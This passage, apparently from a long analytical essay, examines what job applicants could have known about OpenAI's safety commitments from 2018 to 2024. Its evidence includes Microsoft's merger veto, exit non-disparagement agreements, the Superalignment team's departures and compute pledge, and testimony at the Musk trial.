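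Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account needs some caution. But he is making a specific claim about a provision in a written contract, and he says a colleague saw it too. His figure of eighty per cent is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have stopped competing with a safer project and helped it without a merger, for instance by ending its own training runs and lending the other project its staff. The veto did let an investor block a merger, which would have been the most complete form of help.

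For recruits, how Amodei learned about the veto matters more than its exact legal effect. He was a senior research leader who had made the merge-and-assist clause his first demand, and he still found out only by reading the contract. An outsider had very little chance of learning about the veto. The clause remained in the Charter, and OpenAI kept showing it to applicants for years without mentioning the veto.

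By January 2023, Fortune (2023) had reported, citing documents it had seen, that in return for Microsoft's new investment Altman and his team would "effectively have to hand over control" until OpenAI had made enough money. The deal did not change who could appoint the directors, so OpenAI's statements about nonprofit control remained formally correct. A recruit who read both the article and those statements had good reason to ask what the nonprofit could do if Microsoft objected.

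### The founders of Anthropic leave

The clearest public warning before 2023 came at the end of 2020, when the Amodeis, both vice-presidents at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found a rival. Such a joint departure was unusual, but they said so little about their reasons that well-informed outsiders were still guessing in August 2022.

Part of the story came out in 2026. In private notes quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei described months of worsening relations with Altman and concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." In one meeting, Altman told the Amodeis that a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei called the executive in, and he denied saying it. Altman then denied making the claim, according to someone who heard about the meeting. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

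Someone considering an offer in 2021 knew none of this, and the facts she could find were mixed. Hilton wrote that at the time of the split, the main alignment group had seven members besides those working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Four of the seven were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. But most of the interpretability research stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, left to co-found Anthropic. A critic replied that the alignment team was the wrong group to count, because many people who cared about safety had other jobs, including engineering, and a substantial number of them had left with Amodei.

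A former employee gave a more useful account in the same comments. He wrote that OpenAI had sped up AI progress without adequately weighing the downsides. Plenty of safety-minded staff had objected, he said, and their objections were "ultimately related to many departures", though not to his own. Anyone could read an insider's explanation from August 2022 onward. Before that, an applicant would have had to ask people who had left, many of whom had signed contracts that made it risky to answer.

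### The exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed those contracts in May 2024, in a report that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. Their non-disparagement agreement barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

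Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, giving up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. He had resigned by April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Hilton signed when he left in 2023, and said he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and should never have had a provision allowing it. Even if OpenAI never took back equity, the threat of losing it can keep people quiet.

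A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much less an applicant can learn from former employees' silence under such a contract. Suppose each researcher who leaves a troubled lab has a 30% chance of criticising it in public, compared with 5% at a healthy lab, and that they decide independently. If five people leave and none speaks up, their silence is about 4.6 times as likely at the healthy lab (0.95⁵ ÷ 0.70⁵), so an applicant has good reason to be reassured. Now suppose a contract cuts both chances to a tenth, 3% and 0.5%. The same silence is then only about 1.1 times as likely at the healthy lab, and an applicant can learn almost nothing from it. Someone who had not heard of the contract would have used 4.6 when the correct figure was 1.1.

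Current staff could not easily have warned her, because people received the agreement with their exit paperwork. A few outsiders seem to have known about it. A commenter on Hilton's post, apparently writing before Piper's report, mentions OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and points out that an absence of criticism therefore proves less than one would hope. An applicant could also easily have asked OpenAI what she would have to sign if she left, and even a refusal to answer would have been informative. But this is an unusual question to ask about a new job, and few people would have thought of it before 2024.

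After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and would release former staff who had signed its standard agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) counted more than 500 people who might have signed. Few had publicly confirmed their release, so the post invited anyone who was free to criticise the company to say so on a shared list. Piper was more confident that the releases had gone out. She knew of two exceptions. One was people who had signed before 2019, who could get a release by asking. The other was people with mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise them. She thought the leaders of Anthropic were probably in the second group, which would help explain their long silence.

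Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements with some departing staff, and later said it regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. A cautious recruit could not have avoided the problem entirely by choosing Anthropic over OpenAI.

### Hilton's post and its revisions

Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* is probably the best record of what an applicant could learn in the summer of 2022. He was an OpenAI researcher at the time and wrote it to tell people in the AI safety community what to expect from the company. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft, as did several colleagues who later became critics or left over safety, including Leike, Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. An applicant who had asked these colleagues about OpenAI that summer would probably have heard something similar.

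The post included several things that a recruitment page would have left out. Hilton estimated that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Alignment staff were therefore about a fifth of the researchers and, since researchers made up around half of the organisation, about a tenth of everyone. He wrote that only a minority of employees would name existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining. He also thought that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had created a somewhat competitive spirit in the field. He guessed that if OpenAI had to choose between speeding up and slowing down its capabilities work, it should slow down.

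One commenter estimated that only about ten full-time equivalents were really doing safety work. The two figures differ mainly because Hilton counted InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make a model follow instructions, and WebGPT, which trained a model to search the web. The commenter thought InstructGPT mostly made the product more useful, and that WebGPT pushed the field towards more dangerous systems. Other commenters disagreed, partly because they knew some of the people on these projects and believed they were motivated by safety. An applicant could not have settled that argument by counting staff, but she could have asked which projects her own team would work on and judged their value for herself.

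Some of Hilton's other critics said he had refuted claims that hardly anybody made, such as that OpenAI was unaware of the danger of a race, and had skipped the serious charge that it was making the race worse. One wrote a parody whose narrator clears up misconceptions about the tobacco company Philip Morris at the urging of a friend who works there. Others objected that OpenAI's research strategy was to wait for experiments to reveal problems that would appear only once it was too late to fix them.

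Most of these were warnings that OpenAI's plan was bad. Few commenters predicted that the company would abandon the plan, and a recruit who favoured experimental work could reasonably have discounted much of what they said about strategy. One objection did bear directly on whether OpenAI would change course. Hilton had cited the Charter to show that OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI, and a commenter answered that a company's own declarations are weak evidence of what it will do. The Charter's merge-and-assist clause is a good example. Hilton quoted it in full to show that OpenAI took racing seriously, and Altman reviewed the draft. Amodei says he had read Microsoft's veto aloud to Altman three years earlier. There is no sign that Hilton knew about the veto.

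He has reassessed the post three times. In December 2023 he wrote that it had conveyed some useful information but had come across as more defensive than he intended, and that he mainly regretted bringing up the Anthropic split, which he could not do justice to. He had left OpenAI by then, and the exit agreement still applied to him. He has not said that the agreement influenced his review, but without knowing about it, readers who took his mild tone as a former insider's free opinion lacked important context.

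In May 2024, after the agreements had become public, a reader asked him how the post had held up. He stood by every point as true when written, except his opinions that OpenAI's leaders cared about reducing existential risk and that their disagreements with the alignment community were largely about facts, so that clear enough evidence would change their minds. He also thought he might have overstated how good a place OpenAI was to work on existential risk. In March 2026 he added that many of the claims no longer held, and warned that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth." He still roughly endorsed his 2024 assessment of how accurate the post had been when written.

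By his own account, then, Hilton's factual claims held up, but his claims about his leaders' motives did not. If his later view is right, he misjudged leaders he had worked with, so it is hard to blame an applicant for making the same mistake after a few interviews. One commenter did hold Hilton partly responsible, arguing that the failure of his defence had been at least somewhat predictable. The former employee's warning about departures and the objection about the Charter support that view. Both were reasons to doubt the leadership in 2022, though neither came close to proving the doubts right.

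### Doubts among the leadership, 2022–2023

By the time Hilton published, people much closer to Altman had begun to record their own doubts. Murati put hers in a private memo in 2022. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said Altman had at times deceived her and had set executives against one another. Khaleej Times reports that she still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, because she feared the company would fall apart.

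Zilis testified that the board also "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any real communication to directors. Directors also learned late that Microsoft had released an early version of the chatbot in India without completing a required safety review. According to the New Yorker investigation, Altman had briefed them for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting. Hilton, who was still at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "was kind of completely ignored". A researcher and at least one other employee knew, so an applicant with good contacts might have heard of the India release before the directors did.

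In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever gave directors a long document making the case against Altman. It is usually described as 52 pages long, though The New Yorker's reporters refer to about seventy pages of Slack messages. He sent the material as disappearing messages because he was worried about Altman's reaction. The reporters compared it with Amodei's notes and found no single decisive incident in either. Both men described many smaller incidents, such as Altman offering the same job to two people or misrepresenting safety requirements.

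A record like that is hard to pass on to an outsider. A friend inside the company might have told an applicant one or two of the stories, but each would have sounded like ordinary office politics. Only someone who had collected dozens could have seen a pattern, and the people who had were executives with strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Was the Charter a facade?

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees tried to put their own account on record in Musk's case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed their brief as friends of the court, outsiders to a lawsuit who offer to help the judge decide it. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, as NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform* reports, and most had worked in safety or policy. They included Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Campbell and Adler. They argued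 that ending the nonprofit's control would betray employees who had joined because of it, and that a company answering to shareholders could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

One of them, Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration, calling the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He had come to believe that OpenAI had used it "all along as a facade". Altman had at first denied knowing about the exit agreements, but documents with his signature later came to light. Markov concluded from this that Altman had lied to employees about the agreements and was therefore probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the Charter.

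Markov had financial reasons to stay out of the case, since a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares that could lose value if Musk won. He also worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration is good evidence of how a researcher who had trusted the Charter came to see it. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended in 2018, because he inferred their intentions from something that came to light six years later.

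Other facts fit his view only partly. The leaders' private agreement in 2017 and the merger veto of 2019 suggest that management would give up some of its public promises when it needed money. But a company that wanted the Charter purely for show would have had little reason to state in investor contracts that the Charter took priority over profit, or to leave a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. The record fits a sincere commitment that management weakened whenever it came under financial pressure at least as well as it fits a deception planned from the start.

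If the Charter was a trick from the beginning, a sharp applicant in 2018 might have spotted signs of it. If the commitment eroded later, she had much less to notice, and people who joined in 2021 or 2023 had a greater duty to be suspicious than she did.

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. But the twelve had complained that the nonprofit would lose control of the business, as OpenAI was then proposing, not that it would disappear. OpenAI also pointed out that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was a public benefit corporation. The comparison was fair in that some of the twelve had accepted at Anthropic the corporate form they opposed at OpenAI. But Anthropic had not recruited them by promising nonprofit control.

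The judge refused to accept the brief, writing in a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before the court at that stage. Friends of the court normally supply legal argument, while facts come from witnesses whom the other side can question, so her refusal has no bearing on whether the twelve were telling the truth. It did mean that their account went untested until Campbell testified at the trial a year later.

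In the same order, the judge dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because Musk had agreed to fund OpenAI before its founding announcement of December 2015 and had helped to write it, so he could hardly say it had misled him. Most recruits, by contrast, read such statements after other people had written them and then decided whether to take a job. The judge did not have to consider whether the statements had misled those recruits.

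### The register of signs

The table lists the main signs by date, including some that should have reassured a recruit. The third column describes the situation at the time, regardless of what came out later.

| Date | Sign | Status at the time | What an applicant could have made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat | Public | Reassuring, though the funder had family ties to staff |
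| 2017 | Leaders and Musk agree on a future for-profit structure | Hidden | Nothing |
| Early years | Executives consider the "countries plan" | Discoverable | Leaders had poor judgement about money, but staff could stop them |
| 2018 | Charter commits OpenAI to the cutting edge of capabilities | Public | Safety work would take place inside a company pushing AI forward |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company and Microsoft's $1 billion | Public | Commercial pressure would grow |
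| 2019 | Karnofsky does not vote for the conversion | Hidden | Nothing |
| 2019 | Microsoft gains a veto over mergers | Hidden | Nothing |
| End of 2020 | The Amodeis and colleagues leave | Public, but not their reasons | Senior people had fallen out, possibly over safety |
| 2021 | Most interpretability research stops | Discoverable, public from August 2022 | A whole line of safety work could depend on a few people |
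| August 2022 | Hilton's staff estimates and his critics' replies | Public | Capabilities researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by three to one or more |
| 2022 | Murati's memo and directors' anger over ChatGPT | Hidden | Nothing |
| By early 2023 | Release in India without the required safety review | Discoverable, with good contacts | Rules on safety reviews were not firm |
| January 2023 | Reported terms of Microsoft's new investment | Public | Nonprofit control might be weak in practice |
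| Until May 2024 | Exit agreements | Mostly hidden | Silence from former staff looked more reassuring than it was |
| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever's document | Hidden | Nothing |

Two of these judgements are debatable. At least three people knew of Microsoft's veto in 2019, and Amodei could have told a friend about it after he left. Anyone who thought to ask could have learned of the exit agreements. Moving both into the middle group would make the standard somewhat stricter for recruits from 2021 onwards and barely affect anyone who joined earlier.

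### What a careful recruit could have known

A careful recruit in 2018 could have learned from OpenAI's Charter that the lab meant to build the most capable systems it could. She could also have worked out that donations might not be enough, since Musk had left the board that February and staff could have told her about the strange ideas executives had considered for raising money. The obvious question was how the lab would pay for its plans, and an honest answer would have included the for-profit structure that its leaders had discussed the year before. She would have learned something even from a vague reply, and if she never asked, she missed the most valuable evidence within her reach. She had little reason to suspect bad faith, since the lab had not yet broken any large promise that an outsider could see.

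By 2021 an applicant had many more reasons to hesitate. OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money, it was selling a product, and many of the people who shared her concerns had just left to start a competitor. Any careful applicant would have asked both the people who had gone to Anthropic and the alignment researchers who had stayed why the others left. Those who stayed would probably have told her that the work was going well and that leaders supported it, which is roughly what Hilton wrote the following year. Those who had left might have answered guardedly or not at all. Without knowing about the exit agreements, she could easily have taken that as a sign that the quarrel had been personal. She could have known that there had been a serious dispute and that safety was probably part of it, but she couldn't have learned the details she needed to judge who was right.

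The mid-2023 recruit had the most evidence. She could have learned from public sources that capabilities researchers greatly outnumbered alignment researchers, that a former employee blamed many departures on disputes over speed, and that Microsoft might have effective control of OpenAI. Altman's recent Senate testimony and the company's new pledge of computing power for the Superalignment team were more reassuring. She could have asked Leike who would enforce that pledge and whether it was in writing. Friends on the staff might have told her about the release in India. But Sutskever, the team's other leader, was very unlikely to tell a job applicant about his concerns about Altman, which he later testified he had been considering since around the end of 2022.

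## Reading the 2024 departures as evidence

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023. Within eleven months, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed it. Many of their colleagues had left by the end of 2024. Critics often cite these departures as proof either that the recruits were naive to join or that OpenAI broke its word. The people who left gave a wider range of reasons than these critics tend to mention, and some gave none.

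### Who left and what they said

The best-known departures of 2024 are below, with the main reason each person has given.

| Who | Month | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, alignment researcher | February | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April | Lost trust in the leadership |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher | April | Did not resign: OpenAI fired him |
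| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May | A personal project |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | May | The company's priorities and a shortage of computing power |
| John Schulman, co-founder | August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | October | Limits on what he could publish |
| Rosie Campbell, AGI readiness researcher | End of the year | OpenAI closed her team |

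Saunders and Kokotajlo had stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders. Saunders, who spent three years at the company, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes Kokotajlo telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leaders and doubted that they would handle AGI responsibly.

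Both men were predicting how OpenAI would behave, and a colleague with the same information could reasonably have been more hopeful. Saunders also made factual claims. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

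Leike's complaint was about priorities and resources. He had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world to research how to align superintelligent systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. On leaving, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His posts did not accuse anyone of lying. He finished by telling the remaining employees that they could change the culture and he was counting on them, Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike evidently thought others could still do some good by staying.

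Brundage and Campbell left because they could no longer do the work they wanted. Brundage, who had been at OpenAI for more than six years, cited constraints on publishing in his farewell announcement and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Because he said that no frontier lab was ready, his statement is weak evidence that OpenAI was worse than its competitors. Campbell followed when OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team.

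Sutskever gave no hint of a grievance when he left. He said he was leaving for a project that was "personally meaningful", according to Wccftech. Hetzner (2024) quotes his farewell post, in which he called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous", endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that two years later he confirmed under oath that his 2023 memo to the board had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He might have believed both the praise and the accusation. But nobody could have learned from the farewell what he thought of Altman's honesty, so a friendly goodbye from OpenAI in those years is poor evidence that someone left content.

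Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight more people who left after Sutskever and Leike: Schulman, Todor Markov, Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Markov explained himself the following year, when he called the Charter a facade. Schulman went to Anthropic and wrote at the time that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. This is the clearest statement in the company's favour by a departing safety researcher. Goldman's article does not give reasons from the other six. Kokotajlo suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

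Aschenbrenner's case is different because he didn't choose to leave. OpenAI fired him for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Aschenbrenner has said that the document he shared with outside researchers contained nothing sensitive. Depending on whether he is right, OpenAI either treated an internal critic harshly or enforced an ordinary rule. In either case, his firing does not show that he had given up on the company, so he should not be counted among those who resigned over safety.

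### How many left

Kokotajlo also supplied the most widely quoted figure, telling Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

This was one person's estimate, and he had left four months earlier, although he still had friends doing safety work there. He was counting people who worked on long-term AGI risks, not the larger number who worked on the safety of existing products. It is also unclear how he treated new hires, or people whom OpenAI had moved to other teams. As a partial check, Kahn reported that about 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it in May. Adding the four members who had already left (Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Sutskever and Leike) gives about 29, so Kokotajlo may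 have been counting roughly the same group.

If he was anywhere near right, ordinary turnover cannot explain the fall. Suppose 20% of such a group would normally leave over eight months, a high rate even for a technology company. If 30 people decided independently, the chance that 14 or more would leave is about one in a thousand. In reality, people follow leaders they admire, and competitors recruit several colleagues at once, so a large exodus is likelier than that calculation implies. But the exodus was still unusual, even if those factors contributed to it. Something happened at OpenAI in 2024 that made safety researchers much keener to leave, or made competitors much more attractive to them.

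Kokotajlo's explanation was that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about AGI safety. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Two months later, Brundage made a complaint about publishing that fits this account.

### The promise of computing power

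Leike's complaint about resources is easier to check than a loss of trust, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount of computing power, or "compute". In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the same post, it promised to spread that 20% "over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence.

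Both versions refer to a fixed amount, the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever the company had at any given time, which would have become a far larger amount as it bought more chips. Leike's comment that day was easy to read that way. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes him as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and reports that he was impressed.

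OpenAI also did not specify how much computing power the team would get in any one year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the company meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. Outsiders had no figure for the team's actual share until April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put it at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, one researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

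| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year, as a share of July 2023 capacity | Was 1–2% of the company's total enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | No, by a wide margin |
| 5% each year | 5% | Only if total capacity had grown at least 2.5 times |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | Yes |

The pledge and the reported share in the middle row have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. If the July 2023 capacity is counted as 100 units and OpenAI's total had doubled by early 2024, 1–2% of that total would have been 2–4 units, still short of 5. To reach 5 units, the total would have had to be 250 units at a 2% share, or 500 units at a 1% share.

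OpenAI has a reasonable defense on the last row. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. A plan like that needs most of its computing power at the end. "Secured" may also have included capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. On this reading, the four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the promise as written.

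But a plan to spend heavily later does not explain why managers turned down modest early requests. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's six sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, although the team's total budget never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not reply to Kahn's questions.

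Kahn's six sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power started. Five said that it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working with the team. He had been the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about computing power. The sixth said that the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true if the team was already short in the summer of 2023 and shorter still by the new year. Murati's remark, if The New Yorker reported it correctly, supports the sixth source, because it implies that the commitment was already unrealistic when OpenAI announced it.

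When the shortage began matters for judging the people who joined the team. If it began with the crisis, those who accepted offers in July or August 2023 relied on a promise that later events undermined. If it began at once, they relied on a promise that at least one senior executive thought the company could not keep, and by the autumn an applicant could have found that out by asking people already on the team. Even in July, she could have asked how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Nobody seems to have had an answer, so she would have known not to rely on the number.

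### Whose 20%?

OpenAI has publicly defended itself by saying that its promise covered safety work across the company, not just the Superalignment team. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if it did not plan to, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had committed to allocating at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to safety over several years, had always meant this to cover work across the company, and was still honouring the commitment. Altman repeated on X that it applied to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. Neither man said how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

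The original announcement partly supports this defence. OpenAI called the team its chief bet in basic research but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have given some of the computing power to researchers elsewhere in the company without breaking its promise.

But the purpose of the commitment changed. In 2023 OpenAI promised the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. By 2024 Kwon and Altman were describing a commitment to safety in general. If OpenAI now counts tests and filters for ChatGPT towards the 20%, it is including work it had once listed separately. It is impossible to tell whether it does without the company's own figures.

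OpenAI's reading of its own words is defensible, but it has a poor record of doing what most people, including its own researchers, took them to mean. Leike later told The New Yorker that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Campbell under oath

Most of the people quoted in 2024 spoke anonymously or on social media, so nobody could cross-examine them. Campbell's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is therefore stronger evidence. She said that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was "very research-focused" and people commonly talked about AGI and safety. She also thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team had done, according to Piedmont Exedra. That work included studying the danger that a few companies could end up with most of the world's AI capability.

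Campbell's most specific example was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India through the Bing search engine. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the internal group that reviewed models before release, had not yet evaluated it. She was concerned about the precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety procedures before the technology became more powerful. She did not claim that the release had put people in much danger. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports this part of her evidence.

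The evidence for this incident had looked much weaker two years earlier. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Platformer complained that they offered few details. In the New York Times that day, Kokotajlo made one specific allegation, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Campbell's sworn account and The New Yorker's reporting both support Kokotajlo. The signatories had said that confidentiality agreements kept them from being more specific, and in this case at least, their vague claim had a factual basis.

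The trial also produced evidence of a separate problem with safety reviews. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Former director Tasha McCauley gave similar evidence about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers had asked their expert witness to assume that something like this happened, and Murati and McCauley, who both had first-hand knowledge of the company, testified that it did.

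Campbell, whom Elon Musk's lawyers had called as a witness, made some concessions useful to OpenAI under cross-examination. She accepted that the lab probably needed significant funding to build AGI and agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. She had also supported Altman's return in November 2023. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said she had understood this to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, and had feared that Microsoft would otherwise absorb the company.

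The concession about money helps OpenAI explain why it turned to products. The comparison with xAI matters to someone choosing between the two companies, but OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still have drifted far from where it was in 2021. Her reason for backing Altman affects how we should read the staff protest that brought him back. Like her, Sutskever said he supported Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. Observers at the time could easily have taken both of them for satisfied employees.

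### What Altman and Brockman replied

When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote on X that they were grateful for everything he had done, and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. They then described a different approach, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. They wanted a tight feedback loop, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

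This is the best case for reading the departures as a disagreement over methods. A manager could sincerely believe that researchers learn more from testing real systems than from preparing for hypothetical ones, and could move people and chips to that work. Researchers whose programme lost those resources would naturally see the move as a retreat from safety. The AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun would go further than OpenAI did. They think concern about AI threatening humanity is overblown, and on their view OpenAI was right to discount the fears of the researchers who left.

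A shift towards practical testing does not explain all of the evidence. A company that favours such testing should be especially careful about its own release procedures, and the accounts of India and GPT-4 Turbo concern those procedures. Nor does a change of method excuse a promise of resources that an executive reportedly thought unrealistic. Ng, Li and LeCun may be right about the danger, but OpenAI had recruited people by saying that it took the danger seriously.

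An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety and security committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams and could work on similar projects there.

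An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made that point more strongly in 2026. He wrote that the alignment team, which he belongs to, was one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power, and that when a team dissolves, the reason usually has to do with the people involved rather than the team's function. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, accepts that it does a good deal of alignment work, though he doubts it would be enough for superintelligent systems. Other people at the company were less reassuring. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and when the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew.

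Roon's claim may well be true of 2026. It does not contradict the accounts of 2023 and 2024, because a company can give one team too few resources and later give its successor enough.

### What the departures can show

The departures are good evidence about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. The people who left had worked there, some gave up a lot of money to speak, and later testimony supported several of their claims. The departures are much weaker evidence about whether someone should have foreseen the trouble in 2018 or 2021.

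The 2024 exodus is strong evidence that OpenAI drifted, but weak evidence about when the cause arose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of such an exodus is 10% if OpenAI never drifted, 70% if it meant its early promises but they eroded after it began selling products, and 80% if its commitment was weak from the beginning. The exodus is then seven or eight times as likely if there was drift of either kind as if there was none, so it should persuade most people that drift occurred. But someone evenly split between the two kinds of drift would move only from 50% to about 53% in favour of weak commitment from the beginning.

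Even strong proof that the commitment was always weak would not show that an applicant could have known this, because signs such as Microsoft's merger veto were hidden from her. A critic has to point to something she could have learned before she accepted the job.

A Platformer writer had seen the same pattern at Meta and Google as at OpenAI: a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritises their work for a time, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and breaks up the team in a reorganisation after some of them speak out. He compares the people who left OpenAI to Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed in December 2020. An applicant to OpenAI in 2021 could have read about Gebru and asked why her own team would fare better. She would have had to allow for OpenAI's nonprofit board, which Google lacked, and for companies whose safety teams had survived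 without making the news. Still, she could have used this evidence when deciding whether to join, unlike anything from 2024.

The leavers' accounts of when OpenAI changed mostly favour the people who joined before ChatGPT. Campbell described the OpenAI of 2021 as a research organisation that later changed. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". That plan was to test models for long-term risks, get companies to commit voluntarily to thresholds, and use the results as a template for laws. He said his concerns about the culture began before the board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI was a better place for safety work in 2021 and 2022 than when they left.

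### Who speaks and who stays

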